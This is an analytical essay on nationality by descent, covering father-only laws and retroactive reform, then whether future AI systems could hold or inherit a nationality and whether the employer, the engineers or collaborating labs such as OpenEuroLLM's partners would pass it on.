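Correcting father-only nationality laws retroactively gives people a nationality they lacked without taking anyone else's away. Opponents can reasonably say that a law should not change a family's status eighty years later, since states need to know who their nationals are and people need to know which country they belong to. The main risk is to the new nationals themselves, who might become liable for military service or lose another nationality without having asked for the change.

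Germany avoids this risk by requiring a declaration, but people who do not hear about the procedure by 2031 may lose their chance. Italy sets no deadline of its own and treats people as citizens even before they claim. This is more generous but leaves the state unsure how many citizens it has.

Certainty also matters to claimants. By 2025, Italian courts had been accepting claims like Mariam's for sixteen years. The Turin judge who referred the Venezuelans' case argued that the government could have given people a reasonable time to apply. He also pointed out that Germany's restrictions in 2000 applied only to later births. The law journal article *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell’Unione* criticises the Italian limits for providing no individual assessment and no real transition.

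The Corte costituzionale distinguishes people whose citizenship the state has already recognised from those who have yet to establish it. The first group has stronger grounds for relying on the old law, since its members have used their rights. But for years the government told maternal claimants that they did not qualify, so it is hard to hold their lack of recognition against them.

### Numbers

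Suppose every couple in Pietro's family has one son and one daughter, and everyone marries a foreigner. Under the father-only rule, each generation after Pietro's has two nationals: both his children, two of his four grandchildren, and two of his eight great-grandchildren. Under a retroactive either-parent rule, all his descendants are nationals, which doubles the number among the grandchildren and quadruples it among the great-grandchildren.

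The concern about numbers is therefore serious for countries with many emigrants. According to the Corte costituzionale's *Ordinanza 147/2026* (2026), the Italian government's lawyers argued that unlimited citizenship by descent could give millions of people with no genuine connection to the EU access to its territory. They also pointed to possible effects on security and social benefits.

The same arithmetic shows how many people the old rule excluded because of an ancestor's sex, and that the rule crudely limited the number of nationals abroad. A generational limit like Britain's, set after the grandchildren, would treat sons and daughters equally. In Pietro's family, it would produce four nationals among the grandchildren and none in the next generation.

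### Weak ties to the state

Marco may never have visited state A or learned its language. Four Italian courts raised this problem in cases about citizenship by descent generally, arguing that giving citizenship to people whose only connection with Italy is an ancestor distorts the idea of a people governing itself. The Italian Constitutional Court answered in 2025 that parliament should choose the remedy. It said parliament could reasonably consider language, culture, residence or the number of nationalities a person holds, and judges had no legal basis for choosing among so many combinations.

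Weak ties are a good reason to limit nationality by descent, but they don't justify excluding only women's descendants. If Rosa had a brother, his grandson would be Marco's second cousin and might know just as little about A, yet the old rule would make him a national. In *La cittadinanza «virtuale» degli oriundi italiani*, Cherchi (2026) argues that if Italy requires a real connection from emigrants' descendants, it should also make citizenship more accessible to foreigners who have settled, studied and worked there.

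The case for repair is strongest for the excluded child, especially one who lives in the mother's country or has no other nationality. It weakens over the generations as families settle elsewhere. A reasonable standard is to give descendants the nationality they would have had if mothers had always been able to pass it on, subject to the limits that applied to fathers' descendants at the time. *Romein* shows that courts can apply this standard without reconstructing every family's choices.

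A later limit that applies to everyone can still have unequal effects. Italian families descended through men could apply through the consulates for decades before the 2025 deadline, and those recognised as citizens by then keep their citizenship. Families whose claim passed through a woman to a child born before 1948 had a secure route through the courts only from 2009, so they had much less time to apply.

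## 2017 to 2026: proposals to give AI systems a nationality

### Sophia

On October 25, 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that a robot named Sophia had become a citizen. Hanson Robotics, an American-founded company with headquarters in Hong Kong, had built the robot with a woman's face and body. The announcement followed a public interview with the robot at a Saudi investment conference.

The announcement was most likely made for publicity and probably had no legal effect. Cato Unbound's 2018 essay *Citizen Robot* considered readings that ranged from complete equality with humans to a purely symbolic gesture, and reported that many people saw the award as an advertising stunt. It also asked whether anyone could still own the robot, since nobody can own a citizen. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, still call the award's legal effect unclear. Neither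 account mentions any right that the robot gained, such as residence or consular protection.

The essay contrasted the award with the position of Saudi women, who it said needed male relatives' permission to pass citizenship to their children. UNHCR describes a different but still unequal rule, under which a Saudi mother's child with a foreign father can apply for citizenship only on reaching adulthood. The criticism is fair even if the award was symbolic, because the government was celebrating a robot's citizenship while withholding automatic citizenship from these children.

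If Saudi Arabia's award of nationality to Sophia had a legal counterpart, it was naturalisation by decree. Saudi Arabia did not claim that Sophia had inherited its nationality. Descent would have linked the robot to other countries, through either the company or its chief executive, David Hanson, who called himself the robot's "father and friend".

### AI systems as objects

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander and colleagues find that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. When a self-driving car causes an accident, courts look for fault in the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, much as they hold an owner responsible for a dog that bites. The US Copyright Office accepts only legal persons as copyright holders, and the patent office rejects applications that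 name an AI system as the inventor. As an object, an AI system cannot hold a nationality either.

Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which Alexander co-wrote. The Tennessee law took effect as a public act in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. According to FastDemocracy's summary, it excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

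The early laws were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. Newer bills are about AI itself, and some also deny that it can be conscious. Ohio's would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", and Wisconsin's would have barred them from marrying. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed another, which would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

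These state laws change little immediately, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop state judges from recognising AI systems as persons. They could not prevent Congress from giving an AI system American nationality, because nationality is a federal matter. But the states register births, so a state with such a law would have grounds to refuse an AI system a birth certificate, which most Americans use to prove their citizenship.

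Supporters' most practical argument is that if an AI system were a person, a company might blame it for harm and leave victims to sue a defendant with no money. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI is a tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) explains that Tennessee's sponsors were concerned about robots serving as chief executives and chatbots standing for election. Others give a religious reason. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that only humans are made in the image of God, so no future ability could make a machine a person.

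Critics reply that legislators are deciding too early. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out that none of the laws or bills it examined has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. AI Frontiers adds that legal personhood might one day improve accountability. If an autonomous system caused harm and no human was at fault, a court could take the system's assets or restrict its access to computing power.

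The concern about responsibility is serious, but addressing it does not require a ban on personhood. Employees are persons, and courts already hold employers liable for some of their acts. A legislature could make AI companies liable in the same way. The critics exaggerate, however, when they call the bans permanent, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The declarations about consciousness are harder to defend, because legislators cannot settle a question of fact by voting on it.

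### Companies and people

Alexander and colleagues are a human rights lawyer, a philosopher and a civil lawyer. They ask which legal status for AI would keep the law free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They do not assume that AI systems will be conscious or deserve rights on moral grounds. They conclude that treating the systems of 2025 as legal objects causes fewer problems than treating them as legal persons would. Their proposals concern more advanced systems that people might want to marry, name as heirs or free from their owners.

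Such a system could become a person in law as either a fictional legal person or a natural person. A fictional legal person, such as a company, exists because the law creates it, and the law decides which rights it has. A natural person already exists, and the law recognises that person through a legal identity, usually by registering the birth. The authors stress that a natural person does not have to be biological. They also reject the idea that company status could be a first step towards legal identity, because nothing can turn a company into a natural person.

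| | Object | Fictional legal person | Natural person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A car | A company | A human being |
| Where its rights come from | It has none | The law grants them for practical purposes | Basic rights come from what the person is |
| Can the state end its status? | Not applicable | Yes, for example by dissolving a company | Only in extremely limited circumstances |
| Nationality by descent? | No | No | Yes |

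Companies have a kind of nationality, but it usually depends on where they are registered or headquartered, not on their founders' nationality. If AI systems became persons in the way companies do, the question of which creator passes on nationality would probably not arise.

Company status for AI has some political support. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a proposal for "non-human corporations". Alexander and colleagues accept that this approach has advantages. Lawmakers could choose the rights and duties that suited them, and they would not have to decide what an AI system really is. But Alexander and colleagues raise three objections.

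If lawmakers created a company for an AI system, the new legal person would be the company, not the system. A man who runs an art supply shop through a company is also separate from it, but he can control it because he is already a person. The AI system would remain an object, with no right to control its company. New Zealand's Whanganui River has a similar arrangement, in which Māori and government representatives act for the river. That works because nobody seeks to marry or employ the river, and it makes no requests.

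Their second objection is that the state can withdraw a company's rights. A court can dissolve a company, or disregard its separate status to hold the people behind it liable. Rights that can be withdrawn would be a poor basis for protection against slavery, because that protection is valuable only if nobody can take it away.

Third, companies have the wrong rights. They can own property and sue, but they cannot vote, and letting them vote would give extra votes to the people who control them.

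The paper also argues that official bodies and experts have rejected the idea. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused. In 2018, 285 politicians, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter. But this opposition is a weak reason to prefer legal identity, because the paper admits that legal identity would also be controversial.

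The first objection matters most for nationality, because a passport issued to a company would do nothing for the AI system the company was meant to represent. The second is less decisive, because states can take nationality away from human beings too, within limits, which makes it less secure than the basic rights the authors have in mind.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and assign as needed, and they reject the choice between the two kinds of person. Father-only rules similarly split nationality, since mothers held it but generally could not pass it on. Alexander and colleagues would regard such arrangements as a warning. They cite Canadian women, who could vote in federal elections from 1918 but did not count as "persons" eligible for the Senate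 until 1929. The example shows that a partial status can be unstable, but not that every partial status would be. An AI system might reasonably have a duty to pay for damage, for example, without having a vote.

### Counting AI systems

A state needs to know how many nationals it has and be able to tell them apart. For humans this is rarely difficult, because each person has one body and a birth certificate can still identify its holder decades later. Alexander and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI systems. Developers can copy a system, retrain it, merge it with another or delete it. A chatbot may run on a different server each time someone uses it, and a single conversation may draw on machines in several countries.

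Suppose a national of state A counts as the parent of an AI system, and the company that owns the system runs 10,000 copies at once. State A gains one new national if the person is the underlying model, or 10,000 if each running copy is a person, though many of those copies may exist for only a few minutes. Retraining the system might be like education, which leaves a person's nationality unchanged, or it might replace one person with another who needs their own nationality.

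Lawmakers could choose a definition, as they do for companies, but it would have to correspond to a real individual because, according to the paper, a legal identity recognises someone who already exists. The paper acknowledges that company status has the advantage of not requiring this.

They also acknowledge that it would be hard to decide which systems qualify, because lawmakers would have to choose criteria, define them and find a way to detect them. They compare this to the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed deeply about who was a refugee but still produced a definition that officials could apply. The comparison suggests that lawmakers could draft a definition, but it offers less reassurance about detection, because an asylum officer already knows that the applicant is a person and only has to decide whether that person is a refugee. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*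 (Ward, 2025) proposes agency, self-awareness and an understanding of other minds as necessary conditions for personhood, and finds the evidence inconclusive on whether existing systems meet them.

### What a claim by descent would require

Alexander and colleagues discuss citizenship as something a state could grant to an AI system once the system had a legal identity, but they do not ask whether it could inherit a nationality from its makers. They mention parents mainly as people who may be liable for what their children do. Because most AI systems are not born, they suggest that a court or government office issue an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. The UN definition of legal identity that they quote lists name, sex, and place and date of birth as examples of the details to register. It does not mention parents, so a certificate could establish that a system was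 a legal person without providing any basis for nationality by descent.

A claim by descent would need four things:

- a holder of rights
- an event that counts as birth
- a recognised parent
- a state willing to confer its nationality

No AI system meets the first condition today, since the law treats all of them as objects.

The date of birth matters because officials usually check the parent's nationality on that date. An AI system has several possible dates of birth, including the start of training, the end of training and the public release. An engineer might be a national of country A when training begins in January, exchange that nationality for country B's in March, and see the system released in June. The system would take A's nationality if the start of training counted as its birth, and B's if the release did. An existence certificate could fix the date. It would also have to fix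 a place, because many states limit nationality by descent for children born abroad, and the system may have been trained on servers in more than one country.

The third condition is having a legal parent. Adoption shows that a person can be a legal parent without a biological tie, so a legislature could in principle extend parentage to engineers or companies. But parents have duties to their children and do not own them, whereas a company normally owns the AI systems it makes. A law that let a company be both parent and owner would resemble American slavery, in which a man could own his children. Recognising the company as a parent would mean ending or restricting its ownership. Lawmakers would need to choose among the engineers, the employer and any collaborating labs only after settling ownership.

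The fourth condition is the easiest for a single government to meet, because each state decides who its nationals are. Other states might not accept the result, since there is no established practice of recognising AI nationals. No state has to offer an AI system nationality. The Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as a human being, so its protection against statelessness does not cover AI systems. Sophia's case met at most this fourth condition, and a state's willingness did not give the robot any clear rights.

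### The case against such claims

Some critics think nationality for AI is premature, while others think it is wrong in principle. The first group has a strong case. Even Alexander and colleagues, who favor legal identity for some future systems, think the AI systems of 2025 should remain objects. The Regulatory Review, which opposes the bans, says no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. Refusing nationality to a system that has no interests does not harm it.

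Marshall (2023), in *No legal personhood for AI*, argues that discussions of civil rights for AI are premature and that society should first protect the rights of the people whom AI affects. A government could in principle do both, but officials' time and public attention are limited, and statelessness and father-only nationality laws are harming people now.

Some critics object in principle that AI systems are the wrong kind of thing to have a nationality. For some, this follows from religious belief. Others argue that nationality belongs to people who share a political community, depend on its protection and have to live somewhere, whereas an AI system can run in several countries at once and does not need a home in any of them. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, observes that advocates present it as the next step in a long expansion of rights, sometimes by analogy with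 the emancipation of enslaved people. Enslaved people were human beings whom the law wrongly treated as property, and married women were adults whose nationality the law wrongly made dependent on their husbands'. Comparing AI systems to either group assumes that an AI system is a someone, which is still an open question.

Alexander and colleagues answer that if future systems did have the relevant qualities, treating them as property would create a class close to slaves. This is a good reason not to rule out legal personhood forever, but it does not establish a right to any particular nationality, because stateless people also have the right to be free from slavery.

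Another problem with descent is that it is usually automatic. States can accept this partly because human families grow slowly, but a company could copy an AI system thousands of times in a day. If each copy inherited a nationality and the vote that normally comes with it at adulthood, the company could create enough voters to decide an election. A state could withhold the vote or count all the copies as one national, but AI systems would then have a different kind of nationality from the one human children inherit. Granting nationality by individual decision would avoid this problem, and the state would not have to decide who the system's parents were.

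## Employer or engineer: is it arbitrary to count only one?

Suppose a French engineer works in California for an American AI company and helps build a system that a future law treats as a person. If nationality passes only through the employer, the system can be American but not French. If it can also pass through the engineer, the system can be both.

Companies and their engineers already have different nationalities. Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov, discusses a US Commerce Department directive that barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. The ban included foreigners on the company's staff, even engineers who had helped build the models. The directive relied on a doctrine that treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as exporting it to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United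 States.

### Who made it and who owns it

American copyright and patent law both have to settle who made something when an employee did the work, and they settle it differently.

In copyright law, the author is normally the person who creates the work. The main exception is a "work made for hire", which includes anything an employee prepares within the scope of the job. The employer "is considered the author" of such a work from the start, so the employee has no author's rights to transfer. The employer also owns the copyright unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing.

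Commissioning a work does not make someone its author, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence et al. v. Reid* (1989) shows. The Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a group working to end homelessness, planned a Nativity scene with a homeless family on a steam grate. It commissioned the sculptor James Earl Reid to make the figures, and neither side mentioned copyright. CCNV's members chose the subject and title, checked on Reid's progress, and insisted on a shopping cart for the family's belongings when he suggested suitcases. After the two sides disagreed over taking the statue on tour, each registered the copyright.

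The trial judge sided with CCNV because it had been the driving force behind the statue. The Supreme Court instead asked whether Reid was an employee in the ordinary legal sense, and held that directing his work did not make him one. It found that he was not an employee because he practised a skilled trade in his own studio with his own tools, worked on the statue for less than two months and chose his own hours. The Court also wanted people to know from the outset who would own a copyright. If ownership depended on how closely the customer had supervised the work, they might not know until it was finished. CCNV could still argue that it was a joint author.

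Under U.S. patent law, rights in an invention belong first to the human inventor. In *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that employment alone does not give an employer title to an employee's invention. Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the inventor with an autoworker, who has no claim to the cars he builds. An employer can own an invention, but its title generally has to come from the inventor, usually through a written assignment.

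The inventor in that case was Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher who devised a way to measure HIV in blood while working at the company Cetus. He had signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to Stanford. To gain access to Cetus, he signed another saying that he "do[es] hereby assign" to the company whatever resulted. An appeals court read the Stanford form as a promise to assign in the future and the Cetus form as an immediate transfer, so the rights went to Cetus. Stanford argued that a statute on federally funded research had given it the invention automatically, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

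| | Copyright in an employee's work | Patent on an employee's invention |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the maker | The employer | The human inventor |
| How the employer becomes the owner | Automatically, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing | Usually by written assignment from the inventor |
| Equivalent nationality rule | Only the employer passes on nationality | The engineer can pass on nationality even if the employer owns the system |

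Both laws concern commercial rights, so neither determines who should pass on nationality. But patent law shows that a legislature can recognise an employer's ownership without denying that the engineer made the system.

It also shows how easily engineers could lose such a right. According to the Court, research institutions generally have policies requiring employees to assign their inventions. If engineers could also assign the right to pass on nationality, employers would soon require this in employment contracts, and an either-creator rule would become an employer-only rule in practice. A system's nationality might even depend on whether a form used the words "agree to assign" or "hereby assign". A mother cannot give up motherhood in an employment contract, and a legislature that wanted engineers to count would similarly have to stop them from signing the right away in advance.

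### Four accounts of what was wrong

Whether an employer-only rule would repeat the fault of father-only rules depends on what that fault was. The history supports four accounts:

- Father-only rules demeaned mothers by treating them as lesser citizens.
- They left children unprotected when the father's nationality did not reach them.
- They relied on a parent's sex, which is poor evidence of a child's real ties to a country.
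- They gave the father power over the child and the mother.

A law can be at fault on one account and not on another. From 1964, West Germany let a married mother pass on her nationality if her child would otherwise be stateless. That protected the child but still treated the mother as a substitute for the father.

### Does the rule demean engineers?

Equal nationality laws matter for women themselves. Harrington (2025), in *Gender Discriminatory Nationality Laws and the Principle of Gender-Equal Citizenship*, calls reform of these laws an important entry point to equal citizenship. A report to the UN Human Rights Council describes equal nationality laws as crucial to women's empowerment. On this view, a father-only rule wrongs a mother even if her child gets a good nationality from the father.

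This account does not apply well to engineers. People can take up and leave the role of employee, and states have no history of treating engineers as lesser citizens. An engineer can also start a company and so control the creator that is counted, whereas a woman could do nothing to gain a father's status under a father-only law.

The better argument for an employer-only rule is that it does not express a judgment about what kind of person the engineer is. The case should not rest on consent. An engineer who takes a job knowing the rule is in much the same position as Ethel Mackenzie, who lost her citizenship because she had married knowing the law. If accepting a job were enough to justify the rule, it would justify almost any rule about employees.

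If a legislature counted only employers because many engineers were foreign and it distrusted foreigners, the rule would demean those engineers for their origin, even though its text mentioned only employers.

### Would it leave AI systems unprotected?

Statelessness could harm an AI system only if it had interests. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, which they summarise as sentience and the capacity for self-governance. If they are right, an employer-only rule would not harm today's systems.

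Alexander and Simon think a future system that met those criteria would plausibly have a right to continued existence. They point out that people rely on states to enforce their basic rights. A system without a nationality would still have its basic rights, but no state could claim it as a national when taking up its case with another government.

The five ways in which a father's nationality can fail to reach a child, according to UNHCR, all have counterparts for an employer:

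| Problem with the father | Equivalent problem with the employer | Would counting the engineer help? |
|---|---|---|
| He is stateless | It is an informal group with no nationality, or a company that no longer exists on the system's date of birth | Yes |
| His state's law does not cover the child | Its state does not let companies pass on nationality, or excludes systems trained abroad | Yes, if the engineer's state has a broader law |
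| He is unknown | Someone released the system anonymously | Probably not, since the engineers may be unknown too |
| He cannot complete the formalities | It is bankrupt or has lost the training records | Only if the engineer has other proof |
| He refuses to complete them | It wants to keep the system as property | Yes, if the engineer does not need its permission |

An employer could plausibly have no nationality. CCNV, for example, was an unincorporated association, so no state had registered it as a company. States can also dissolve the companies they create, as Alexander and Simon note, so a government could remove a system's only recognised parent by an administrative decision, which it cannot do to a human father. Dissolution after the system's date of birth would matter if nationality depended on an application, but not if it were automatic.

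Refusal to register is probably the most serious risk. A father usually gains little by refusing to register his child, but a company that refuses to register an AI system as a person keeps a valuable asset.

Suppose, for illustration, that the employer's route fails for one system in ten and any one engineer's route fails half the time. If the failures are independent, also counting one engineer reduces the share of systems without a nationality from one in ten to one in twenty, and counting three engineers from different states reduces it to one in eighty. In practice, the failures would often have the same cause. For example, if every engineer needed the company's records to prove a contribution, the company could block all of their claims by withholding the records.

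### Is the employer a good guide to a system's ties?

When courts asked whether a parent's sex was relevant to a legitimate aim, they were comparing two people who could have equally strong ties to the child and to their countries. An employer and an engineer are less alike, so counting only one of them is easier to justify.

If the aim is to connect an AI system with the state best able to hold someone responsible for it, the employer's nationality is useful evidence. The company decides what to train and when to release it, and it has assets a court can reach. An engineer's nationality is weak evidence of any of this. The French engineer may have lived in California for twenty years, and a colleague from India may have worked on the system for only a month.

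If the aim is to find the society the system belongs to, neither creator is reliable evidence. A company can register in one country, train a system in another and sell it in a third. Better evidence would include where the system runs, which regulator supervises it and where the people who depend on it live. This evidence might work well for a robot that has spent years in one household, but it could point to dozens of countries for a widely used chatbot.

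Abiri and Kochenov make a related criticism of the American directive. They argue that citizenship is a bad tool for managing AI's dangers, which come from what a model can do and how someone uses it. A malicious American could misuse a model as easily as a foreigner could. Likewise, a state that wanted to control a risky AI system would do better to regulate its use than to rely on its creators' nationality.

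An employer-only rule would therefore be a crude guide to a system's ties, but counting every engineer would usually be cruder. The main exception is a small project. If one person in Nairobi builds a system alone for a shell company registered on a Caribbean island, the engineer's nationality is much better evidence of the system's ties than the employer's, and a rule that ignored it would be hard to defend.

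### The employer as owner

Father-only laws gave men power over their families as well as recognition, and in Sudan a married father can still block the mother's application.

An excluded engineer would lose much less than mothers did under these laws. Engineers do not normally raise the systems they build or live with them as family, and they can move to another employer without leaving a child behind. The greater concern is the employer's power over the system, because the employer normally owns it.

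That power would include choosing the system's nationality. Alexander and colleagues point out that AI companies are already free to create and control other companies. Under an employer-only rule, a company could employ its engineers through a subsidiary in whichever state gave AI nationals the fewest rights. It would only have to register the subsidiary, whereas a father who changed nationality to affect his children's status had to live with the change himself.

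Counting engineers would not necessarily solve this problem. Virginia's slave law made a child's status depend on the mother, and slave owners gained from it because they controlled her. An engineer depends on the employer for a salary, for access to the system and perhaps for a work visa. If engineers had to apply to pass on their nationality, many would hesitate to do so against their employer's wishes. Automatic nationality would help, since nobody would have to apply. So would an independent guardian with access to the company's records and the power to act for the system.

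These measures would have limited value while the company still owned the system. Alexander and colleagues observe that the solution to slavery was to emancipate enslaved people, not to create companies with controlling interests in them. A second nationality would similarly leave the owner in control.

### A neutral rule can still exclude

An employer-only rule would not necessarily be fair just because it mentioned neither sex nor race, though its supporters could argue that it was. In *Manufacturing Statelessness*, a 2022 law article, Jain argues that states often produce statelessness deliberately through criteria that look impartial, and identifies three: time, territory and administrative practice.

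Dates are her most developed example. After the Soviet Union broke up, Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship to people whose ties to the country predated the Soviet occupation, and to their descendants. Both governments defended this as a way to undo an illegal occupation, but it left many Russian-speaking residents stateless. In Estonia, people with "undefined citizenship" made up a third of the population. Myanmar's 1982 law gives citizenship to members of recognised national groups that had permanent homes there before 1823, and the government says the Rohingya are not one of them.

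Officials can also exclude people by interpreting an undefined word. Côte d'Ivoire's 1961 nationality code based nationality on descent from an Ivorian but did not define "Ivorian". The authorities classed the Dioula people as foreign migrants, refused them identity documents and destroyed documents they already had. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that this violated their right to a nationality.

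"Employer" would need a careful definition for the same reason. Under the test in CCNV's case, a company that engaged its engineers as independent contractors might not be their employer, so a system they built might have no recognised creator. A state might also require the employer to be registered there on the day training ended and to supply certified training records. Together, these routine-sounding conditions could exclude systems built by volunteers or bankrupt start-ups, and a company could avoid the rule by moving its registration elsewhere the day before training ended.

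Jain wants courts to make more use of indirect discrimination, the principle that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts a particular group at an unjustified disadvantage. An employer-only rule would affect countries unevenly. Abiri and Kochenov say that the resources to build the most advanced models exist almost nowhere outside the United States and possibly China, although American labs recruit researchers from around the world. Most AI nationals would therefore belong to one or two states. This probably would not wrong France or India, because no state has a right to a share of the world's nationals, and French and Indian engineers would lose little.

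Jain's examples also differ from an employer-only rule because they involve people who had lived in a country for years or generations, and governments that she believes meant to exclude them. A legislature might choose the employer simply because companies are easy to identify. Her argument is a reason to check which systems would end up without a nationality, but it does not show that every neutral rule is secretly meant to exclude.

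She also warns that registration campaigns can do more harm than good when the law is unfair. A public register of AI systems could have this effect if companies supplied all the entries, because a missing entry would look like proof that a system had no claim.

### The case for the employer

The employer has practical advantages over engineers that fathers never had over mothers. Engineers change jobs, while the company usually remains responsible for the system through years of updates. It knows who worked on each version and when training began and ended. Courts and regulators can also deal with one party instead of tracing hundreds of former employees.

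Counting every creator is unwieldy when the team is large. If a thousand people of forty nationalities worked on a system and each of them counted, the system could have forty nationalities, and the laws of those forty states might impose conflicting duties on it.

A rule could count only engineers who made a substantial contribution, but someone would have to decide what was substantial. A dozen paid assistants helped Reid with his sculpture at various times, yet only he and CCNV claimed the copyright. In Stanford's case, Roberts thought it would be very surprising if a single dollar of federal funding could give a university title to an employee's invention. It would be just as odd if one line of code could give an AI system a nationality. Under patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, but that test is hard to apply when hundreds of people each contributed part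 of the idea.

Employers might add that they paid for the work. Justice Breyer made a similar argument in his dissent in Stanford's case, asking why the public should pay twice for an invention when it had already funded the research. Paying for a system is a good reason to let a company profit from it, but not to let the company alone pass on nationality, just as a father's wages were no reason to ignore the mother's nationality.

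The other arguments justify putting the employer first, but not ignoring the engineer when the system can't get a nationality through the employer. A dissolved company offers no continuity, and one that withholds its records offers no administrative convenience. A better rule would use the employer's nationality first, then that of a small number of lead engineers if the system would otherwise have none. Unlike Jordan's exceptions for mothers, this fallback should apply regardless of why the employer's nationality is unavailable.

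A fallback of this kind was not good enough for mothers, because it still ranked them below fathers. Engineers have less reason to object to ranking below the employer, so the same arrangement could be fair to them. It would also protect the AI system in most cases where an employer-only rule would fail.

### When AI does the building

AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI labs. Anthropic, for example, has said its model Claude writes most of the company's code. Engineers increasingly direct and review this work instead of writing each line themselves.

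This makes it harder to say that an engineer made the resulting system. Patent law would favor an engineer who decided what to build and how it should work, because it emphasizes conception, but copyright law would not, because it emphasizes turning an idea into a finished work. An engineer who describes what is needed, checks progress and asks for changes does roughly what CCNV did, while the AI system does the sculptor's work.

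The AI system that wrote the code has no nationality to pass on, so a rule that counted only the main maker could leave a new system without one, like the child of a stateless father under a father-only law. An employer-only rule avoids this problem because the company's nationality does not depend on how much code its staff write. A fallback to engineers could still work if it counted the people who directed the training and were responsible for the result, however little of the code they wrote.

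If a state recognised an AI system as a national, it would have to decide whether that system could pass on its nationality to the systems it built. If it could, nationality could pass from one model to the next without further human involvement. Italy limited citizenship by descent for emigrants' families only after many generations, but a state would need to set a limit for AI systems before the first of them built a successor.

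## Lead lab or collaborators: rules for a system with several makers

An employer and its engineers have different roles, so a law might reasonably rank one above the other. Collaborating labs are often much more alike. If a university in Prague and one in Oslo build an AI system together, the only relevant difference may be that one coordinates the project.

These two universities really are partners in the OpenEuroLLM project. Its 20 members are building open language models for European languages, and they announced their first official model, Prelude 9B, on December 2, 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes a model that predicts the next piece of text and cannot hold a conversation, so it is not a candidate for personhood. But a more advanced system could have the same makers,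 and a law on AI nationality would have to decide which of them count.

### Who does what in OpenEuroLLM

Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from ÚFAL, the Charles University institute in charge, lists partners in nine countries: six in Germany, four in Finland, two each in France, the Netherlands and Spain, and one each in Czechia, Italy, Norway and Sweden. Norway is the only country outside the EU.

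| Work | Partner | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Charles University | Czechia |
| Co-leadership | AMD Silo AI | Finland |
| Technical lead | University of Turku | Finland |
| Training data | University of Oslo and Prompsit | Norway and Spain |
| Evaluation | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany |
| Community building | Tübingen AI Center | Germany |
| Supercomputer used to train Prelude | Cineca | Italy |

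A rule that counted only the coordinator, Charles University, would make the system Czech. Bringing 20 organisations together and managing a project that the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* values at €37.4 million is real work, but it is a poor guide to who built the model. The clearest evidence is a report on the training data, *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025). Its 11 authors come from five partners in Norway, Spain, Finland and Italy, and none lists Charles University as an employer.

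The computing power also comes from elsewhere. In December 2025, the project received more than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers, in Finland, Italy, Germany and Spain, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). The Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* quotes the coordinator, Jan Hajič, as saying that the first year's results were due especially to the "core partners". If some partners did much more than others, counting all 20 equally would also misdescribe the work.

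### How existing law chooses a lead maker

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even for free. If company B builds a model for company A, and A places it on the market, A, not B, is the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

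According to the same summary, the provider for a consortium is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* also expects a case-by-case assessment. This would be unreliable as a nationality rule. The system is Czech if Charles University is the provider, but it may have no nationality if the provider is the consortium, because consortia under EU grants are usually agreements between their members and not legal persons. OpenEuroLLM's public documentation for Prelude names only the consortium as the developer.

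The ambiguity matters less for the Act's own purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must publish summaries of their training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risks must also evaluate them, report incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Regulators need someone who can do these things, and the partners can agree among themselves who will. The provider can be based outside the EU, but it must then generally appoint a representative there.

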